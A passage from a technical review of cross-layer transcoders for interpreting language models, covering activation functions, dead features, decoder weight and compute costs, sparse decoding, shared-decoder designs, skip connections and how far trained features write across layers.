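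Better reconstruction doesn't always mean a better graph. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction of the four but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths through the graph that avoid errors.

BatchTopK did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training but lost that advantage when run without a batch. It ranks activations across a random mixture of thousands of tokens, which a researcher tracing one prompt doesn't have, so each feature needs a fixed threshold instead. The standard procedure sets the threshold by averaging the feature's smallest activation that survived selection in each of many training batches, leaving out batches where the feature never activates. Because features tend to activate in bursts, the average comes from the batches where the feature was most active, and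 its smallest surviving activation tends to be high in those batches. This makes the threshold too high, especially for rare features. With these fixed thresholds, L0 fell from 360 to 289 and unexplained variance rose by about 2 points.

Some of that rise comes from having fewer active features. By the same scaling estimate as before, cutting the budget from 360 to 289 would raise unexplained variance by about 0.8 points. The rest presumably comes from having the wrong features active.

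### How the budget spreads over the layers

Layers differ in how hard they are to reconstruct. When every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base gets 10 active features, unexplained variance is about 5–12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15–19, and under 4% in the last layer.

Cross-Layer TopK shifts active features toward layers that are harder to reconstruct. Most of layers 10–22 get 12 to 14 active features each, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16, while layer 36 gets only 0.9. Over layers 5–27, the number a layer receives correlates at 0.85 with its unexplained variance under the equal budget. As a result, reconstruction improves in the first 27 layers, by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the hardest ones, and gets worse in the last nine, by up to 2.2 points. Reconstruction improves on average across layers, but the change might not help a researcher who cares mostly about features near the output.

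Difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. Layer 3 is easy to reconstruct but gets 13.8 features, while some of the last layers get few features even though they are fairly hard to reconstruct, with about 25% of variance unexplained under the equal budget. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features, which can write to all the later layers with little overhead and so help reconstruct them. JumpReLU produced a similar pattern without an explicit budget, but with larger differences between layers, from 1.35 features at one to 28.49 at another.

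Other CLTs have distributed their active features differently across layers. Lange and colleagues trained one with JumpReLU on GPT-2, and its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, trained jointly in otherwise the same way, had similar numbers at every layer. In the Google DeepMind experiments that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe, the number generally rose through the model and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. These studies differ in model, training method and scaling, so it's hard to say why their results differ. They all find few active features in the last layers.

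### Is JumpReLU worse than TopK?

Zhuo and colleagues compared TopK with a JumpReLU CLT on Qwen3, but they didn't test the 2025 tanh recipe. Their JumpReLU penalty was proportional to the squared difference between L0 and a target of 360. This penalty pushes L0 down less as L0 nears the target, while the reconstruction loss keeps pushing it up, and L0 got stuck at 452. A larger coefficient would have pushed harder, but Zhuo and colleagues found that many features die if L0 falls too fast. The comparison therefore shows that TopK beats one version of JumpReLU, but not how it compares with the tanh recipe at equal sparsity.

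How well JumpReLU works may depend a good deal on the version used. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post about sparse autoencoders, describes the original JumpReLU method as very hard to train. L0 hardly moved until about a billion tokens into training, and increasing the penalty seemed to have no effect before then. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the penalty as expected and training needed far fewer tokens. Its autoencoders also seemed to beat BatchTopK at high L0 on a test of how well a few features can identify a concept. These results come from autoencoders on single layers and involve a different JumpReLU penalty from Zhuo and colleagues' quadratic one. Still, given these differences between versions, a weak result with one JumpReLU variant is a poor guide to how well another will work.

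Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published the most direct test of the tanh recipe on CLTs in August 2025. They trained CLTs on GPT-2 for 100 million tokens with JumpReLU, plain ReLU and Per-Layer TopK, using the tanh penalty for the first two, and compared replacement scores at different sparsity levels. JumpReLU did best, slightly ahead of ReLU, but both needed careful tuning. On Llama-3.2-1B, all three performed similarly. They also tried pooling the layers and BatchTopK, and early results were competitive with Per-Layer TopK.

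Ameisen and colleagues also found only a modest advantage for JumpReLU with tanh and suspected that other choices could work about as well. Goodfire used plain ReLU in its GPT-2 CLTs for simplicity.

The choice of activation function probably affects the quality of a well-tuned CLT less than it appears to in the Qwen3 table. It has more effect on how much work the tuning takes. TopK reaches the chosen L0 in one run, and its fixed number of active features also makes faster training easier to implement. Comparing pooled TopK with a well-tuned tanh recipe, at equal L0 on a model of several billion parameters, would be more informative than any of the present results.

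### Dead features

Any method that keeps most features off risks turning some off permanently. A feature that is inactive on every token is called dead. It adds nothing to the output, so the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient to learn from. Dead features are especially wasteful in a CLT because each one can have many decoder vectors. In Draye and colleagues' runs, the number of dead features grew as the sparsity penalty increased.

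For JumpReLU, Anthropic's main remedy is a small extra charge on inactive features:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's value before JumpReLU and $\theta_i$ is its threshold. When $z_i$ is below the threshold, this term pushes it up. Most features are inactive on almost every token, so the pushes add up quickly and $\lambda_P$ has to be tiny. Anthropic uses 0.000003, while *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses ten times as much. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* uses a simpler version that pushes up every feature, active or not.

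Anthropic also sets each feature's initial bias so that about 10,000 features are active on each token at the start of training, and considers this important for avoiding dead features. This initialization requires an encoder bias, which some CLTs lack.

TopK can also leave many features dead. The usual remedy, which Zhuo and colleagues adapted for CLTs, is to train dead features to predict the reconstruction error left by the live ones. Each training step selects the highest-scoring dead features for this, using the same pooled ranking. A dead feature that can predict part of the error gets a useful training signal and may become active again. In Zhuo and colleagues' TopK runs, only about 3% of features were dead at the end, compared with 41.2% in their JumpReLU CLT, which used Anthropic's extra penalty.

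JumpReLU's dead features probably account for some of its poor reconstruction, but not all of it. Zhuo and colleagues found that unexplained variance falls by about 11% when the number of features doubles. This and their result for the budget of active features imply that Cross-Layer TopK would leave about 26.3% of the variance unexplained with 452 active features, or about 28.6% if it also lost 41% of its features. JumpReLU left 32.17% unexplained, so on this rough estimate dead features explain about two-fifths of the gap.

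A low count of dead features doesn't prove that a CLT is good. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that the extra penalty on inactive features can keep alive features that contribute nothing meaningful to the computation. They recommend tracking how often each feature activates throughout training, separately for each layer, which gives earlier warning than waiting for features to stop activating.

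### Sparser training or more pruning

People usually have to read fewer features per token than a CLT's L0, because researchers first prune the attribution graph, removing the features and connections with the least influence on the output. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, pruning leaves about 10% of the nodes and about 0.2% of the edges, and reduces the behavior explained by roughly 20%.

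One can get a small graph by training a very sparse CLT, or by training a less sparse one and pruning more. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared these approaches on GPT-2 by training CLTs at several levels of sparsity, pruning the graphs by different amounts, and comparing replacement scores at each final graph size. To keep the comparison fair, they counted the contribution of every removed feature as error. Graphs were worse when they relied on training alone or too heavily on pruning. They advise training with an L0 about 5 to 10 times the number of features wanted in the final graph. By that rule, an L0 of 360 would suit a graph with about 36 to 72 features per token.

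This advice makes sense because the training penalty and pruning select features by different criteria. The training penalty doesn't depend on what someone will later ask about a prompt, so it may drop a feature that reduces the reconstruction error only a little but matters a great deal for the next token. Pruning is based on influence on the output, so it can keep that feature, but only if the feature was active in the first place. If the CLT is too dense, however, the influence is spread over so many features that no small selection captures most of it.

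## How decoder weights grow with depth, and how to cut them

Decoder vectors make up most of a CLT's weights and account for most of the resources needed to train it. Sparsity reduces the computation needed to use them but not the memory needed to store them, since an inactive feature takes up as much space as an active one.

### Counting the weights

Take a model with $L$ layers and a residual stream of $n$ dimensions, and a CLT with $m$ features per layer. Each layer has one encoder matrix with $m \times n$ weights, so the encoders have $Lmn$ weights in total. Each decoder matrix is the same size, but the CLT needs one for every pair of source layer and target layer. Features at layer 1 write to $L$ layers, features at layer 2 to $L-1$, and so on down to a single target for the last layer. The number of decoder matrices is therefore

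$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

and the decoders have $mn\,L(L+1)/2$ weights. A set of per-layer transcoders needs only $L$ decoder matrices, so a CLT with equally many features has $(L+1)/2$ times as many decoder weights.

The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers and 32,768 features per layer, and the model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Each encoder or decoder matrix therefore has about 134 million weights. The 36 encoder matrices have 4.8 billion weights in total, and the 666 decoder matrices have 89.4 billion. Together they have 94.2 billion, more than eleven times the size of the language model. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have 9.7 billion.

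The same count for some other CLTs, trained or planned:

| Model | Layers | Stream width | Features per layer | Decoder matrices | Encoder weights | Decoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 32,768 | 78 | 0.3 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 136 | 2.1 billion | 18.3 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | about 77,000 | 351 | 4.6 billion | 62.2 billion |
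| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 666 | 4.8 billion | 89.4 billion |

The Llama and Qwen rows can be compared directly because their individual matrices are the same size. Qwen has 2.25 times as many layers as Llama, and its CLT has 4.9 times as many decoder weights. In practice, decoder weights tend to grow faster than the square of depth, because deeper models are usually wider and probably need more features.

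### Operations per token

Without shortcuts, training takes about six operations per decoder weight per token. Computing the output takes a multiplication and an addition, and so does computing each of the two gradients, one for the weights and one for the feature activations. An encoder weight takes four operations, because its input is a recorded activation that needs no gradient.

This gives a way to check the weight count against published figures. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features in total on Gemma 2 2B, with a billion tokens, would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. From the table, the count is

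$$(4 \times 4.6 + 6 \times 62.2) \times 10^9 \times 10^9 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{20}$$

which is about 3% higher. Their estimate for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, is $6.9 \times 10^{21}$, and the same method gives about $7.1 \times 10^{21}$. Part of the gap probably comes from their rounding $(L+1)/2$ to $L/2$. Per-layer transcoders with 2 million features on the smaller model would need about $4.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 8.5 times fewer, though a CLT may need fewer features to do as well.

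Ameisen and colleagues convert their two estimates to about 210 and 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100, a GPU common in AI training, assuming it runs at half its peak speed. Real runs can take much longer. Draye and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2-1B CLT in the table on 300 million tokens in 17 hours with eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, while the same arithmetic would predict about 20. They don't break down where the time went, but a count of operations leaves out the time GPUs spend loading data, reading weights from memory and exchanging results with each other.

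### Memory and network traffic

Stored as 16-bit numbers, the Qwen CLT's 94.2 billion weights take 188 gigabytes. Training needs several times more memory, mostly because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that 16-bit weights work well but that training became unstable unless these averages stayed in 32 bits. At that precision the averages take another 754 gigabytes, and the gradients add 188 if stored in 16 bits. The total is about 1.1 terabytes, enough to fill fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, not counting activations. By the same calculation, a per-layer transcoder of the same width, trained by itself, needs about 3.2 gigabytes.

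Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had some success dropping the optimizer's average of the gradient, which halves the optimizer's share of memory, though they were still evaluating this. In some cases they could also store the optimizer's averages in 8 bits. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) set the corresponding momentum parameter to zero for all the sparse models they trained for Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 family in *Gemma Scope 2*, which suggests that training can work without the gradient average.

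When a CLT is too big for one GPU, the standard approach is to split the features across several GPUs, storing all of a feature's decoder vectors on the same GPU. Each GPU computes its own features' contribution to the reconstruction. The GPUs then have to combine these partial results through an operation called an all-reduce, which adds them up and sends the sum to every GPU.

Each GPU's partial result covers the MLP outputs of all the layers, because features on any GPU can write to any of them. For Qwen, that is 36 × 4,096, or 147,456 numbers per token on every GPU, compared with 4,096 for a single-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues note that each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic for both kinds of transcoder, because they fill a fixed share of its memory with weights. But with a CLT, each GPU sends and receives $L$ times as much data, so they advise putting correspondingly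 more effort into networking.

### Computing only with the active features

In the Qwen CLT, 360 of 1.18 million features are active on a given token. Ordinary matrix multiplication still multiplies the decoder weights of the inactive features by zero. A sparse decoder looks up only the active features' decoder vectors, scales them and adds them.

The encoder can't take the same shortcut in the forward pass, because it has to compare the stream with every feature to find the active ones. The saving therefore depends on how much of the work is decoding. In units of $Lmn$ operations per token, a set of per-layer transcoders with dense decoding needs 4 for the encoders and 6 for the decoders, while a 36-layer CLT needs 4 and 111. If sparse decoding makes the decoders' share negligible, the total falls from 10 to 4 for the per-layer transcoders and from 115 to 4 for the CLT.

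After this change, the two designs need about the same number of operations for equally many features. McDougall and colleagues likewise report that sparse computation reduced the effective operations for their multi-layer models from quadratic to roughly linear in the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues add that the encoder's backward pass can also skip inactive features, which would save a little more, but they hadn't implemented any of this themselves.

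Sparse decoding reduces time by much less than it reduces the operation count. Draye and colleagues measured the number of active features below which sparse decoding is faster than dense decoding. With a 2,048-dimensional stream, it was roughly 20, 50 and 100 for dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features. At the largest size, a GPU can decode all 65,536 features densely in the time it takes to decode about 100 sparsely, so sparse decoding takes more than 600 times as long per feature.

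Memory access limits the speed of sparse decoding. In a dense multiplication, a GPU fetches a decoder vector once and uses it for many tokens. In sparse decoding, each token has its own handful of active features, so the GPU can reuse little of what it fetches and spends most of its time waiting for data. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues could predict the running time of the fastest sparse routines quite accurately from memory speed alone. Running time also varied widely between routines, from 0.84 to 8.35 seconds on their forward-pass benchmark.

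Sparse decoding fits some activation functions better than others. Anthropic's version of JumpReLU sends gradients to features just below their thresholds, and a routine that visits only active features would lose those gradients. Ameisen and colleagues think this might not matter but haven't tested it. JumpReLU training also starts with thousands of active features, when sparse decoding would be slower than dense decoding. Draye and colleagues therefore monitor L0 and switch from dense to sparse decoding when it falls below the break-even point. Their Llama CLT had fewer than 100 active features by a third of the way through training. TopK fixes the number of active features in advance, so programmers can avoid variable-sized data.

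### Splitting the decoder by output dimension

Sparse decoding leaves the all-reduce in place, but a different division of the decoder removes it. Each GPU still holds the encoder vectors for its share of the features. For the decoder, it holds a slice of every feature's vectors, covering some of the 4,096 dimensions in each target layer. Ameisen and colleagues described this arrangement in March 2025 without implementing it, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a version into its open-source training library. Zhuo and colleagues combined it with Cross-Layer TopK. Their training step goes like this:

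1. Each GPU runs the encoder on its own features and picks its 360 best candidates for each token.
2. The GPUs exchange the candidates' scores and find the cutoff for the overall top 360. The result is exact, because a feature in the overall top 360 must also be in the top 360 on its own GPU.
3. They exchange the strengths and index numbers of the features above the cutoff.
4. Each GPU decodes these features into its own slice of the reconstruction and computes the squared error for that slice.
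5. They add up the squared errors, which takes one number per token from each GPU.

No GPU needs the full reconstruction. Instead of sharing 147,456 numbers per token, the GPUs share four for each active feature, or 1,440 per token. Each GPU in the group also has to share 360 candidate scores per token, so total traffic falls by less than a factor of 100.

Zhuo and colleagues timed the scheme on 128 GPUs with 8,192 tokens per batch. They compared three ways of decoding within it that all produce the same output.

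| Method | Step time | Computation | Communication | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder split by feature, dense | 1.025 s | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | – |
| Decoder split by output, dense | 0.552 s | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 1.9× |
| Decoder split by output, active vectors fetched and then added | 0.436 s | 0.334 s | 0.102 s | 2.4× |
| Decoder split by output, fetching and adding in one operation | 0.355 s | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 2.9× |

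More than half of the saved time comes from the new split alone, before any use of sparsity in the decoding, even though the second row involves just as much decoding arithmetic as the first. The improvement in computation time again seems to come from memory. Each GPU now adds its results into a narrow slice instead of a full-width array, which by Zhuo and colleagues' count cuts the decoder's memory traffic by a factor of 2.2. Going fully sparse then reduces the step by about another third. Their formulas imply that the number of operations falls by a factor of about 56 from the first row to the last, while computation time falls by a factor of 2.8.

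At these speeds, training on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 38 hours instead of 111. The benefit depends on the hardware. On one machine with four GPUs, EleutherAI's library reached 47.8% of the theoretical maximum speed when the decoder was split by output and 40% when it was split by feature. The smaller gain makes sense because traffic within a single machine is less of a bottleneck.

Even with these improvements, all the decoder weights have to fit in memory. McDougall and colleagues spread theirs over many devices, but trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They released single-layer transcoders for every layer of all five models in the family, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

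They also started multi-layer models from trained single-layer ones, which shortened the compute-intensive phase of training but didn't reduce the number of weights. Joining the single-layer models directly would have kept many copies of the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and, for every feature they kept, excluded the later features whose encoders best matched its decoder. Training began with a high L0 target that fell to its final value over 50,000 steps. In a crosscoder trained this way, the decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their initial values, which suggests that the single-layer features were a good first approximation.

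### Sharing decoders between features

Several proposals reduce the number of decoder weights. The table gives the size each design would have for Qwen3-8B-Base with 32,768 features per layer, ignoring small terms such as scaling factors.

| Design | Total weights | Tested as a substitute for CLTs? |
|---|---|---|
| Full CLT | 94.2 billion | – |
| Per-layer transcoders | 9.7 billion | Yes |
| Incremental CLT | 9.7 billion | Yes |
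| One decoder vector per feature, rescaled for each layer | 9.7 billion | Yes |
| Per-layer transcoders with skip connections | 10.3 billion | Yes |
| Layer-to-layer maps shared by all features | 20.2 billion | No |
| Each feature writes to at most six layers | 31.8 billion | No |

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested the incremental CLT, which has a single decoder matrix for each target layer. All the features that write to that layer, wherever they read, use the same matrix:

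$$\hat{y}^l = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\,(a^1 + a^2 + \dots + a^l)$$

Feature 7 of layer 1 and feature 7 of layer 5 then write exactly the same vectors to layer 5 and beyond. One can think of them as a single feature with an encoder at every layer and an activation that accumulates from layer to layer. The program keeps a running sum of activations and decodes it once per layer, so an incremental CLT takes no more operations than a set of per-layer transcoders. But it needs more memory for activations, because the gradients for one layer depend on the layers after it.

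In the earlier doubling example, an incremental CLT can reproduce the three MLPs with one feature, just as a full CLT can. It can also adapt when an attention head adds 1 to the direction after the first MLP. An encoder at the second layer could raise the accumulated activation from 1 to 1.5, which would give the correct writes of 3 and 6, provided it can detect what the head added. However, unrelated features with the same index have to share decoder vectors, so training must somehow make features with the same index represent the same concept.

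The researchers compared designs with roughly equal numbers of weights on GPT-2, scoring attribution graphs for 260 prompts. The per-layer transcoders had 131,072 features per layer, the incremental CLTs 98,304 and the full CLTs 32,768. Incremental CLTs scored about the same as per-layer transcoders, so sharing decoders gained nothing by itself. With an added linear connection from each MLP's input to its output, incremental CLTs did about as well as full CLTs. The researchers were still investigating why. The result is promising, but the model has only 12 layers, and at that depth a full CLT has only 6.5 times the decoder weights of per-layer transcoders. The saving would matter much more at 36 layers, but there is no published result at that depth.

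They also tried giving each feature one decoder vector for all its target layers. This was enough for the doubling example, where the three writes differ only in size, but a feature could no longer write a Copenhagen direction at one layer and a Denmark direction at another. The design worked well only after they added a learned scaling factor and offset for each target layer. Even then, it did no better than incremental CLTs on reconstruction error or replacement score, and it didn't reduce the number of operations as they do. One explanation is that features need to write in different directions at different layers, though results from a single small model are weak evidence for that.

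### Skip connections as implied decoders

A skip transcoder adds a linear term to an ordinary per-layer transcoder:

$$\hat{y}^l = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\,a^l + b^l + S^l x^l$$

The matrix $S^l$ has $n \times n$ weights and carries no sparsity penalty. Because it acts on everything in the residual stream, it also acts on what earlier features have written there. Suppose a feature at layer 3 writes a vector $d$, and set aside attention and the rescaling of the stream. The skip connection at layer 4 reads $d$ and adds $S^4 d$ to that layer's output. At layer 5 the stream contains $d + S^4 d$, so the skip connection there adds

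$$S^5 (I + S^4)\,d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The feature behaves as if it had decoder vectors for layers 4 and 5, although training stored only one. All features share the same few matrices, which for Qwen would add just 0.6 billion weights.

In the doubling example, the skip connections can reproduce the doubling without any features if each one copies the direction at its current size. Unlike a single cross-layer feature, they would also stay correct if an attention head changed that size partway through. But skip connections are linear, so they can't switch on for some inputs and off for others. They also pass along whatever is in the stream, including the reconstruction errors of earlier layers.

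Those errors may explain why skip connections did poorly on GPT-2. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skip connections reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity but generally didn't improve the replacement score, except at very high sparsity. A skip connection that passes on an earlier layer's error can improve the reconstruction, but that improvement doesn't count toward the replacement score.

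Results on other models are more favorable to skip connections. On Llama-3.2-1B, per-layer transcoders with skip connections had an overall advantage, though they still fell short of CLTs. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections improved reconstruction at a given L0 on Gemma 3, for both single-layer transcoders and CLTs. In their attribution graphs for one acronym prompt on Gemma 3 1B, versions with skip connections needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post introducing the same models, calls the connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends the single-layer transcoders for attribution graphs.

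One prompt is weak evidence for a general claim about graphs, and counting the features needed is a different test from the replacement score. Still, skip connections brought gains on two newer model families, so GPT-2 looks more like the exception. They seem worth including because they add few weights. But CLTs performed better on all three models, so skip connections have not yet succeeded as a smaller replacement for cross-layer decoders in any of these comparisons.

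### Designs that nobody seems to have tested

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of a CLT might come from linear maps between layers, shared by all features. A feature would have one decoder vector $d_i$ for its own layer $l'$, and its write to a later layer $l$ would be $M^{l' \to l} d_i$, with one matrix $M$ for each pair of layers. The number of matrices still grows with the square of depth, but each has $n \times n$ weights instead of $m \times n$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer and $n$ is the number of stream dimensions. The part of the decoder that writes to later layers would therefore shrink by a factor of $m/n$, which is eight for the Qwen CLT (from 84.6 billion weights to 10.6 billion) and larger for wider dictionaries.

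Skip connections are a restricted version of this idea, in which the map between distant layers must be built from one matrix per layer. Separate maps could represent more, so the fact that skip transcoders fall short doesn't tell us whether the fuller design would work. Both designs are limited because two features that write the same direction at their own layer must also write the same directions at every later layer.

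The closest test from 2026, *fmxcoders*, is on crosscoders. It replaces their separate encoder and decoder weights for each layer with a low-rank factorization, which builds all the weights from a smaller set of shared components. The rationale is that a standard crosscoder has to learn the same feature again at every layer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspected similar redundancy in CLT decoders. But a crosscoder's weights grow only linearly with the number of layers, and its features read from many layers, so success with crosscoders would not necessarily carry over to CLTs.

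One could also limit how many layers ahead a feature writes. If each feature writes to its own layer and at most the next $r-1$, the number of decoder matrices is

$$rL - \frac{r(r-1)}{2}$$

For a fixed $r$, this grows in proportion to depth. With $r = 6$, the Qwen CLT would have 201 decoder matrices instead of 666. The price is that a concept rewritten at all 36 layers would need a chain of six features where a full CLT could use one, which brings back some of the repetition that CLTs are meant to remove. (A limit might also make it harder for a CLT to skip steps that the model really takes.)

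How much a given limit would harm the transcoder depends on how far ahead trained features write. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures the share of a feature's decoder length that lies in later layers, but this share doesn't distinguish the next layer from one twenty layers later. Small decoder vectors aren't reliable evidence of real use either, because the sparsity penalty that Lange and colleagues criticize does little to remove them.

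In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed limited reach as an open question, along with two related ideas: giving later-layer decoders only to a random subset of features, or mainly to the features of certain layers. If a random tenth of the Qwen CLT's features had later-layer decoders, the CLT would need about 18 billion weights. No published work appears to have tested any of these three ideas on a CLT. In March 2026, Draye and colleagues still named cheaper architectures as future work. Zhuo and colleagues trained the full set of 666 decoder matrices that November, and reported that the cost of each run had kept them from going larger.

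## Which layers trained features write to, and why

Whether a CLT needs all its decoder matrices depends on which layers its trained features write to. The reconstruction loss doesn't force a feature to write beyond its own layer, so training could in principle leave most of the later decoders close to zero.

Ameisen and colleagues looked at features from their 18-layer model and from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some mainly help to reconstruct one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between. The researchers had seen a similar range in crosscoders. They don't say how many features of each kind there are.

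### The share of a decoder that goes to later layers

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives numbers for two public CLTs. One covers the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features per layer, and the other covers the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B with 32,768. For a feature that reads at layer $l$ and has decoder vectors $d^{l \to l'}$, the paper defines a cross-layer decoder ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_{l' > l} \|d^{l \to l'}\|^2}{\sum_{l' \geq l} \|d^{l \to l'}\|^2}$$

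A feature that writes only to its own layer has a ratio of 0. Because the formula squares the lengths, a ratio of 0.5 means that joining the later vectors into one gives a vector as long as the own-layer vector. At 0.8, the joined vector is twice as long as the own-layer vector.

The paper compares this ratio with how closely each feature's encoder matches a single neuron in the layer where the feature reads. Both models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two quantities, each computed with its own weight vector. When such a neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to one direction, either the sum or the difference of those two vectors. The paper measures the match as the cosine similarity between the feature's encoder vector and the nearest such direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

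At the four layers examined in each model, features that didn't match a neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a separate group of features matched a neuron well and had ratios around 0.5. Match and ratio were negatively correlated at each of these layers (−0.59 to −0.93).

It makes sense that features resembling neurons write more to their own layer, since a neuron writes only there. Their ratio is still surprisingly high. A perfect copy of a neuron would have a ratio of 0, but these features have about half of their squared decoder length in layers where the neuron writes nothing.

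The paper takes the correlation as preliminary evidence that cross-layer writes don't reflect the original model's computation. But even an untrained feature can have a ratio above 0.8. If a feature's decoder vectors all had the same length, its ratio would be 0.96 at the first layer of Gemma 2 2B and 0.75 at layer 13 of Llama 3.2 1B, the last layer examined in that model. Decoders initialized with random weights of equal scale have about the same ratios before training. A feature that training had barely changed would therefore have a high ratio and an encoder that matches no neuron, which could produce a negative correlation by itself. In the paper's experiment with a single-layer JumpReLU transcoder, most live features moved far from their starting directions, but dead ones did not. The CLT plots include every feature, so dead features may account for part of the pattern.

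### Why a long decoder vector may do little

Even for live features, decoder length is a poor measure of use, partly because it depends on the units. In the doubling example, the cross-layer feature has decoder vectors of length 1, 2 and 4 in the model's own units, which gives a ratio of 20/21, or 0.95. The ratio falls to 2/3 when the layers are rescaled to the same size.

Length also doesn't reflect how often a feature is active. In per-layer transcoders, features that matched neurons were active, on average, more than ten times as often as the others. If the same holds in CLTs, the most active features send the smallest share of their output to later layers, so a count over all features exaggerates the role of cross-layer decoders.

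Writes from different features can also cancel, or come too late to matter. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model completes an acronym with "DAG", and features for the word "Analytics" affect the output mostly through other features at layer 13 and beyond. A feature that reads at layer 13 isn't affected by anything written after that point, however long the later decoder vectors are.

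Reconstruction gives better evidence that writes to later layers have an effect. In the Cross-Layer TopK CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the last layer has only 0.9 active features of its own per token, yet their results imply that the CLT explains roughly 94% or more of that layer's variance. Features from earlier layers probably contribute much of this reconstruction, although a single feature could explain a lot if the layer's output varied mostly in one direction.

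### Contribution maps in vision transformers

A more direct approach is to measure how much each source layer adds to a reconstruction. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) did this for CLIP models, which match images with text. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. These models also have an extra token, the class token, which gathers information from the patches. Its final vector represents the whole image.

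For one token, let $c^{i \to j}$ be everything that the features of layer $i$ write to the reconstruction $\hat{y}^j$. The contribution score of layer $i$ is

$$\frac{c^{i \to j} \cdot \hat{y}^j}{\|\hat{y}^j\|^2}$$

averaged over tokens and images. The contributions add up to $\hat{y}^j$, so the scores for each target layer add up to 1. A layer whose writes oppose the reconstruction gets a negative score.

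Suppose two layers write $(1, 5)$ and $(3, -5)$. The total is $(4, 0)$, and the scores are 0.25 and 0.75. The writes have similar lengths, 5.1 and 5.8, but their scores differ because the parts that cancel don't count toward them.

For patch tokens in a 12-layer CLIP model, each layer's own features accounted for most of its MLP output, and features from neighboring layers contributed modestly. First-layer features also contributed noticeably at every depth, which Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest may come from edges and textures that persist through the network. For the class token, contributions were spread over many layers, and several early layers contributed at least as much as the target layer.

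It's hard to say whether the local pattern would appear in language models, because the TopK versions of these CLTs keep 128 features per token at each layer, compared with an average of 10 in the Qwen CLT. A layer with many features of its own has less need for writes from earlier layers.

The class token's pattern might simply reflect the MLPs' average outputs. The equations for these CLTs include no bias, so the features have to supply those averages, and the score doesn't subtract them. In the first layers, the class token has had little chance to gather information from the image, so its features are probably similar for every image. Such features would be well suited to supplying the averages, and the score would include that contribution.

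To test whether the scores track importance, Chatzoudis and colleagues removed some layers' contributions from the final MLP's reconstruction and measured classification accuracy. They ranked the 12 source layers separately for each image.

| Dataset | All contributions | Top-scoring layer removed | Only top four layers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31% | 59.68% | 59.96% |
| COCO | 43.26% | 42.98% | 43.02% |
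| ImageNet-100 | 80.54% | 74.94% | 80.56% |

On ImageNet-100, removing one layer's contribution lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while keeping only four layers' contributions didn't lower it. The result is less clear on CIFAR-100, where keeping only four lowered accuracy almost as much as removing one. The experiment didn't test randomly chosen layers for comparison, so it doesn't show that the score identifies important layers better than, say, the length of the vectors they write. Removing a large constant vector could also lower accuracy, so the credit early layers get for the class token might still come from their average output.

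### Amplification

Writing to a later layer lowers the loss only if the feature's activation helps predict that layer's MLP output. One reason it might help is that later MLPs keep amplifying what earlier ones wrote.

In many models, the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues report this for their 18-layer model, and Heimersheim and Turner observed it earlier in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before each MLP, so a vector that stays the same size makes up a smaller share of each later MLP's input. If the stream grows by 10% per layer, a vector written at the start has 15% of its original relative size after 20 layers.

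Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that this growth makes room for new information, because a layer can outweigh old information by writing at a larger scale instead of erasing it. Anything the model still uses then has to grow too. MLPs can keep a vector at the same relative size by adding 10% of its current size at each layer, and a CLT can represent these additions with one feature, as in the doubling example.

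If amplification were the whole explanation, a feature's decoder vectors would all point the same way and grow at the same rate as the residual stream. The feature would keep writing to later layers for as long as the model used the information, which could explain why some features write to the last layer and others stop early. The chain of Copenhagen features in the per-layer trace fits this explanation. However, it also implies that a single decoder vector per feature, rescaled for each layer, should do about as well as a full set, and in the GPT-2 experiments it appears to have done worse.

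### Joint computation

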